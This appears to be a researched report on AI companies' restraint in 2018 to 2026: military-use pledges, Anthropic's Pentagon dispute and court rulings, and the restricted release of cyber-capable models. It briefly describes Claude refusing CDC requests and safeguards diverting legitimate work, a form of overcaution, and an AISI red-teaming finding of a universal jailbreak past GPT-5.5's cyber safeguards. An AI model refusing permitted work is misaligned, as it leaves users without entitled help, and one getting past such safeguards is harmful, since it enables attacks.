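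### Google's weapons pledge, 2018 to 2025

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use machine learning to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage, so that analysts would not have to watch all of it. Google's part in the project became public in March 2018. The company said its software only flagged images for people to review. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

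Six days later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI principles that managers later cited as a reason not to release Google's chatbots. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that the company would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge left Google to judge hard cases, such as software that finds vehicles in drone footage, which is not a weapon but can help someone choose a target.

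Google gave up potentially large revenue. The Maven contract was small, but leaked internal emails suggested that the work could grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018 Google also stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it withdrew partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications.

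The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company, took on Maven work, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project. Google moved back towards the military well before it changed its principles. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, after six years and eight months. In a blog post about the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. This is a reasonable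 argument for helping democratic governments, but it doesn't explain why that help should now extend to weapons. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but those promises are much harder for outsiders to check than a list of forbidden products.

The employees who had won the pledge had also lost influence. In 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

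### OpenAI removes "military and warfare"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January it deleted the military ban in a rewrite that it said made the rules clearer. The new version still prohibited customers from harming people and from developing or using weapons. When journalists noticed the change, OpenAI said it was already working with a Pentagon research agency on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording had made it unclear whether this work was allowed.

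A ban on everything military covers a lot of harmless work, so this was a fair reason to narrow it. But OpenAI soon went further than cybersecurity. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Neither OpenAI nor Google had said in advance what would lead it to drop its original refusal, and each decided alone when to do so.

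### The two limits Anthropic kept

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, most of which was uncontested. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

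Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or switch off a model already running on the military's systems. It relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract. The Pentagon did not seem to regard the limits as dangerous. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

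The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Trump administration's secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but not the two that remained in dispute.

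Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law could not meet that concern. Such a promise would not have ruled out autonomous weapons either, because American law does not prohibit them. Campaigners cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but governments have not agreed one.

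The limit on surveillance is a clearer case of restraint than the limit on weapons. Amodei objected to weapons use partly because the model was not reliable enough, and any firm has a commercial reason not to sell a product for a job it does badly. A better model would weaken that objection. But in an essay that January he had also called for "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent governments from using AI for totalitarian ends.

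### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

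On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to replace it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade any company that does business with the military from having commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal letters were dated 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first of its kind applied to an American company.

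The negotiations continued anyway. On 2 March, Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a memo justifying the designation. Two days later he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the orders, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

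### What rival firms agreed to supply

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. AM 920 The Answer's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that the Pentagon had by then cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also reflected a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, so his verdict deserves some skepticism.

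Other companies were already supplying the military. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when the platform opened in December 2025, and xAI agreed that month to provide its Grok models. Hegseth's January order covered every new AI contract, so any firm that signed one after that presumably accepted "all lawful uses".

Anthropic's refusal therefore did not leave the military without advanced AI, just as Google's had not in 2018. The refusal may have made some difference during the changeover, since the Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the military wanted any model for the two forbidden uses at the time. Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict and had said people made the final decisions.

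Some of the rivals' employees took Anthropic's side. A group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in its support, in a personal capacity.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, each in a different court. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one statute is a narrow law about defence supply chains, and Anthropic could challenge its use in an ordinary federal court in San Francisco. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across government purchasing, and challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

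The courts disagreed from the beginning. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her. On 8 April the appeals court declined to do the same, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference with military supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). As a result, Anthropic could keep its work for other agencies but could not sign new defence contracts (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). In June the Pentagon reviewed and upheld the designation (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

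Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on almost everything. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models in use, the government argued instead that the company might send a sabotaged update. Lin noted that the military tests every new model before using it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model. She concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the defence statute did not let Hegseth order contractors to cut all ties with the company.

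On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it could count on the model.

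Lin had examined what were probably some of the same incidents and found little of significance in them. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software supplier, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

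The disagreement stems partly from the wording of the statutes. The defence law concerns sabotage by "an adversary", whereas the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. CCIA, a technology trade group, had backed Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's view that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

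The judges also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the talks collapsed. Lin had already countered that Anthropic's two limits were just as old and had not troubled the Pentagon before either. According to Michael's memo, the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

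Judge Katsas explains convincingly why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. His explanation is less convincing for the broader orders, under which even the housing finance regulator dropped Anthropic. Of the two judges, only Judge Lin was reviewing those orders, so both courts may have reached defensible results.

### Who should set the limits

The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can defund a weapon, but neither chose Amodei. If suppliers could write their own rules of war into a licence, those rules would depend on who happened to run the best laboratory. Such rules would also be dangerous in practice, because a commander can't plan around having to call a supplier for permission. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception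 to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that the people who train a model know best where it fails, and that a company may refuse to sell a service for a purpose it considers unsafe or wrong. The Pentagon had signed contracts with these limits for two years. If it no longer wanted the limits, it could buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

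The two positions conflict less than the language of February 2026 suggests. The government's argument is a good reason to stop buying Claude, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a poor reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its accounts department. Anthropic's argument is weakest during an operation, when a commander who runs into a limit has no time to change supplier. That is a reason for both sides to agree on the limits before the military relies on the system, as they had done.

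On 13 October Anthropic asked either the same three judges or the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it. Morse bases this on a small sample, the three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

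If the ruling stands, other contractors have reason to worry. Henderson pointed out that, on the majority's reading, a company becomes a supply chain risk just by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Google lost contracts by refusing weapons work in 2018 but kept its other government business. A company that sets similar limits now also has to consider whether the Pentagon will bar other contractors from using its products in defence work.

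## AI models and findings restricted in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that would search important software for security flaws. By the end of the month a public model from OpenAI had matched it on some tests, and on 9 June Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies withheld the methods.

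### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic worried that attackers could use Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities (flaws in a program that an attacker can use) and write exploits (code that uses those flaws). Few people can do this for serious vulnerabilities in well-tested software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

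In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

Anthropic attributed these dangerous abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so it could not easily remove them and sell the rest. It had to either withhold the whole model or block dangerous requests, and in April it did not think it could block them reliably.

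Eleven other organisations joined the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model defensively. They were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

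Anthropic described only flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the flaw's details but does not reveal them. Once a fix is out, Anthropic can publish the details, and anyone can confirm that it knew about the flaw in April by checking that the details produce the same code.

Anthropic wanted eventually to offer models of this class widely, but said it first needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it planned to try on a less dangerous model. This condition was clearer than anything OpenAI had said in advance about when it would release the full GPT-2. But Anthropic did not specify how well the safeguards had to work, and it would judge them itself.

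### What the partners found and fixed

On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

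Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Of the 1,752, about 91 percent were real and 62 percent were confirmed as high or critical.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws of every severity disclosed in 281 projects by the same date, of which 97 had been fixed. These counts were early, because the industry's convention gives maintainers 90 days before the finder publishes. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and AI-generated bug reports had already overloaded them. Some asked Anthropic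 to send its reports more slowly.

The backlog had grown three months later, when Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The project was almost five months old, and the total had reached 26,153 findings. Maintainers had received about a tenth of them, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed.

Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, calculates that maintainers had fixed 0.8 percent of the model's findings. That measure is harsh because it includes thousands of findings that nobody had checked or reported. Maintainers had fixed about 8 percent of the flaws they knew about. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which would raise that share to about one in six, but Garrity could not reconcile the dashboard with the ledger. He also found that the model overstated how severe the flaws were. Where both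 ratings were available, the model rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

The project helped organisations with paid security staff much more than it helped volunteers. Mozilla could repair its own browser as soon as it confirmed a flaw. For open-source projects, Anthropic needed people to check each finding and write a report, and then a maintainer had to find time to act on it. Delay also wasted some of the work, since maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic told them.

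### A lead of at most 23 days

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first, the model had to break into small test systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the second, it had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result applies only to poorly defended systems.

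On 30 April, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same tests. GPT-5.5 was already generally available that day (Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 71.4 percent of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. (AISI had first reported 73 percent for Mythos Preview.) The replication lag on these tests was therefore at most 23 days, counting from Anthropic's announcement.

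AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks, April comparison | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Company network, April comparison | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
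| Company network, later tests | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial control system, later tests | 3 of 10 (newer version) | Not solved |

Ten attempts on the company network are too few to show which model is better, since even six successes against three could be luck. The industrial simulation is better evidence that Anthropic still had a lead. Mythos Preview also ranked first in two academic tests of writing exploits. Within weeks, a publicly available model probably matched the one Anthropic announced on 7 April, while the improved version stayed somewhat ahead for longer.

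GPT-5.5 also came with safeguards that restricted customers' use of some capabilities AISI had measured. But AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them to try. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

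In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available, and added that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good if its user did more of the preparation. These alternatives weakened the case for keeping the restriction in May. They count less against the original decision, because Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement and could start repairs before any equivalent was on sale.

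Those involved expected only a short head start. In February AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

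### Fable 5 and the access tiers

Anthropic began by extending the programme on 2 June to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

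Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that general access would need "highly robust safeguards" that the company, and as far as it knew every other developer, had "yet to develop". Anthropic released Fable 5 one week later, on 9 June.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that when a Fable 5 customer makes a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system automatically passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It does the same with some requests that could help a competitor copy the model. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with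 some of these safeguards lifted, only to vetted defenders and infrastructure providers.

The speed of the change is suspicious, particularly as Anthropic had just filed to go public, but there is a plausible technical explanation. On 2 June Anthropic had said it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers ask for similar things. Fable 5's safeguards gave up some precision by diverting harmless requests along with dangerous ones. Anthropic also tested the model with outside attackers before release. Even so, Anthropic had set the exit condition itself, and it declared the condition met nine weeks after announcing the restriction.

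Three days later, on 12 June, the American government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic had chosen to deploy the models and the government overruled it, so this interruption was not a case of Anthropic holding back.

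Anthropic then widened access to the restricted abilities in steps. It let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, and offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for models with fewer blocks. The programme had offered a single level of access to weaker models. It now has three tiers, which include Mythos models for the first time, and applicants request the one that suits their work, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Members of Project Glasswing moved to the Specialized Access tier.

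By November Anthropic was restricting particular uses and selling almost everything else. *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted organisations, and Fable 5.2, which is public, again share an underlying model. On a test of scientific research, where the safeguards sometimes intervene, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Most customers therefore lose very little, and Anthropic loses few sales.

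OpenAI adopted much the same arrangement. By June it was giving unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities only to vetted security researchers, governments and corporate partners, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The security company Escape has joined both this programme and Anthropic's. On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold but that it would soon release the model broadly. It would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few months earlier Anthropic had withheld an entire model because of comparable abilities.

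### Publicity, favoured partners and Anthropic's own use

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models, and criticized Anthropic for expecting people to trust its figures without seeing the details.

Willison, an independent software developer, acknowledged in April that such announcements attract attention, but thought the caution was justified in this case. He found the OpenBSD fix in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who said AI-written bug reports had recently gone from obvious rubbish to real findings.

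Kroah-Hartman's experience only partly supports Willison's case. Linux and the other projects he mentioned were receiving reports from people using ordinary models, so the danger was real, but other models already posed part of it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, had a similar experience, but when Mythos examined curl's code, his team confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities it reported.

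Schneier was probably wrong that Mythos had no advantage, given AISI's later tests. His complaint about missing details is stronger. Anthropic had good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but that does not explain why its dashboard and ledger show different numbers of fixes.

Another objection is that Anthropic gave access first to companies that were already powerful. Most of its named launch partners were among the largest technology companies in the world, and several sell security products or compete with smaller firms that had no access. Johnston (2026) raises the question of who gets access, as well as the extra work for open-source teams. Anthropic answered that a flaw in these partners' software can affect an enormous number of people. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could harm more than 100 million people.

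That is a sound reason to begin with large suppliers, whose customers benefit from every repair. But this approach does less for a hospital or small company that writes some of its own software. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them at the time. The initial donations to open-source groups were worth only 4% of the promised credits, though free use of a model that finds bugs is of limited help to volunteers who have no time to fix them.

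Anthropic also kept using Mythos Preview while withholding it. Some internal use was necessary to test the model and scan open-source code, but the company's researchers also used it to make discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports two improved attacks on cryptography that they found with the model. A developer that withholds a model therefore keeps some of its benefits for itself.

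### Cryptographic weaknesses disclosed without methods

Anthropic published the July findings because they threatened no system in use. One attack weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but only in a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. On 30 November Anthropic also published results on lattice cryptography, a leading basis for systems meant to withstand quantum computers.

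On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies had told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official American post-quantum standards.

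They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop public and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The usual 90-day convention would not work here, because a mathematical weakness in an algorithm cannot be repaired like a faulty line of code. Users have to replace the algorithm, in every system that depends on it, with one that rests on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own replacement by several years and still expect it to take until the first half of 2027, though their critical systems should be ready sooner. Large organisations with older equipment will probably need longer.

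People will not hurry to replace an algorithm unless someone tells them it is weak, but the warning also alerts attackers. The companies described the problem only in general terms, which gave defenders a reason to replace the algorithm without giving attackers much help in finding the weakness. This seems a sensible compromise, although outsiders have to trust the companies and governments about how serious the weaknesses are.

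### The National Security Agency's request

Anthropic and OpenAI's statement did not mention a pause in research, but news reports did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

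VandeHei could not tell whether every company had agreed. A Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), says that all three agreed at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. The report says Anthropic had suspended its work since October and Google had almost entirely stopped in November. If that is right, Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November probably came from earlier research.

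The companies had a capability, a reason to use it and a concern about harm to others, so the pause is a moratorium like the one biologists declared in 1974. But the biologists published their request and said what would end it, while the public learned of this pause from leaks and nobody has announced what would end it. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so. So there may have been more restraint in 2026 than outsiders can count, some of it under government pressure.

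The NSA is considering further restrictions, according to Reuters. Its proposals would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, limit customers' use of commercial models to look for weaknesses, and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding or who would enforce them. Sam Altman supported a government role, telling a podcast on 6 December that encryption was a special case because of the government's strong interest, and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when".

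### Goldwasser's objection

The day before the companies' statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, and she welcomes cooperation with security agencies, but she opposes delaying the discoveries themselves. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest the article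 discloses.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement, although both had reportedly paused. Perhaps they wanted to resume and said so as openly as they could.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point about borders to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the agency's sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A Chinese laboratory would still have to find the same weaknesses, but a 90-day lead would run out before even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own cryptography.

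The best argument for a pause is that spies cannot steal an attack nobody has discovered. But halting new research does not protect the findings the companies already have, which depend on the companies' security. It also stops these laboratories from testing the post-quantum replacements just as the NSA is urging organisations to adopt them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, had thought this was an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because people were still choosing new algorithms and could drop the weak ones.

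Following Goldwasser's distinction, the companies could instead continue the research under tight security and delay publishing whatever threatens systems in use. The NSA's proposed first look at findings could fit this approach. The proposed clearances would fit it less well, because American AI companies employ many foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions for them or take them off the work. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers from other countries might lose access to their own results.

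## What made restraint hold or collapse

Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks, while the American renunciation of biological weapons has lasted 57 years. Seven conditions might explain such differences: few actors with the capability, a technology of little value to its holder, violations that others can see, legal penalties, public stigma, a substitute that meets the same need, and clear criteria for ending the restraint.

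In the table, durations run to early December 2026. "None" under replication lag means another actor already had an equivalent when the restraint began.

| Case | Who held back | How long | Replication lag | Who defected | Exit condition | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | United States, then treaty parties | 57 years so far (United States) | None | Soviet Union, South Africa, Iraq | None | Ban in force, no inspectors |
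| Blinding lasers | United States, then treaty parties | 31 years so far | None | No known use in war since the ban | None | Ban in force, no inspectors |
| Edited embryos | Researchers and most governments | Since 2015, with one breach | 3 years to the first births | He Jiankui | Safety and "broad societal consensus" | No known births since; start-ups preparing |
| Face search | Google, Facebook | At least 15 years so far (Google) | About 5 years | NTechLab, PimEyes, Clearview | Google: undefined privacy protections | Google still withholds it; Meta is considering a limited version |
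| Early language and image models | OpenAI, Google | GPT-2: 9 months; Google's chatbots: 38 months | GPT-2: 6 months; chatbots: 32 months; Imagen: 3 months | Brown students, Character.AI, OpenAI, Stability AI | None that outsiders could check | Released |
| Voice cloning | OpenAI | 21 months before wider sale | None | ElevenLabs, Coqui and others | Consent check and list of blocked voices | On sale to selected customers |
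| Military uses of AI | Google, Anthropic | Google: 6 years 8 months; Anthropic: since 2024 | Google: unclear; Anthropic: none | Palantir, OpenAI, xAI, later Google | None | Google's pledge gone; Anthropic's limits in court |
| Models and findings of 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Mythos class: 9 weeks; cryptographic methods: still withheld | Mythos: at most 23 days on some tests; methods: unknown | OpenAI, with GPT-5.5 | Mythos: safeguards that Anthropic judged; methods: none announced | Safeguarded models on sale; methods secret |

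### Value and substitutes

The most common condition across these cases is that the technology had little value to its holder. The National Security Council's staff saw no clear military use for lethal biological agents. Google had no face search business to protect, and OpenAI kept earning money from preset voices while it withheld voice cloning. Anthropic, by contrast, gave up a lot of revenue by keeping Mythos-class models off the market. Axios reported that when Anthropic began selling Fable 5, it charged twice the price of its Opus models.

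Inferring that a technology was worth little because somebody gave it up is circular, so evidence from before the decision is safer. That evidence is mixed. The Marine Corps wanted laser countermeasures in 1995 but wanted thirteen other things more. Google lost a chance at a $10 billion contract because of its weapons pledge, yet kept the pledge for more than six years. Anthropic has kept its two military limits at an estimated cost of several billion dollars in revenue.

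A better predictor of whether restraint holds may be how much a firm or state would lose by continuing to wait after a rival deploys the technology. Google had little to lose by waiting in face search but a great deal to lose in chatbots.

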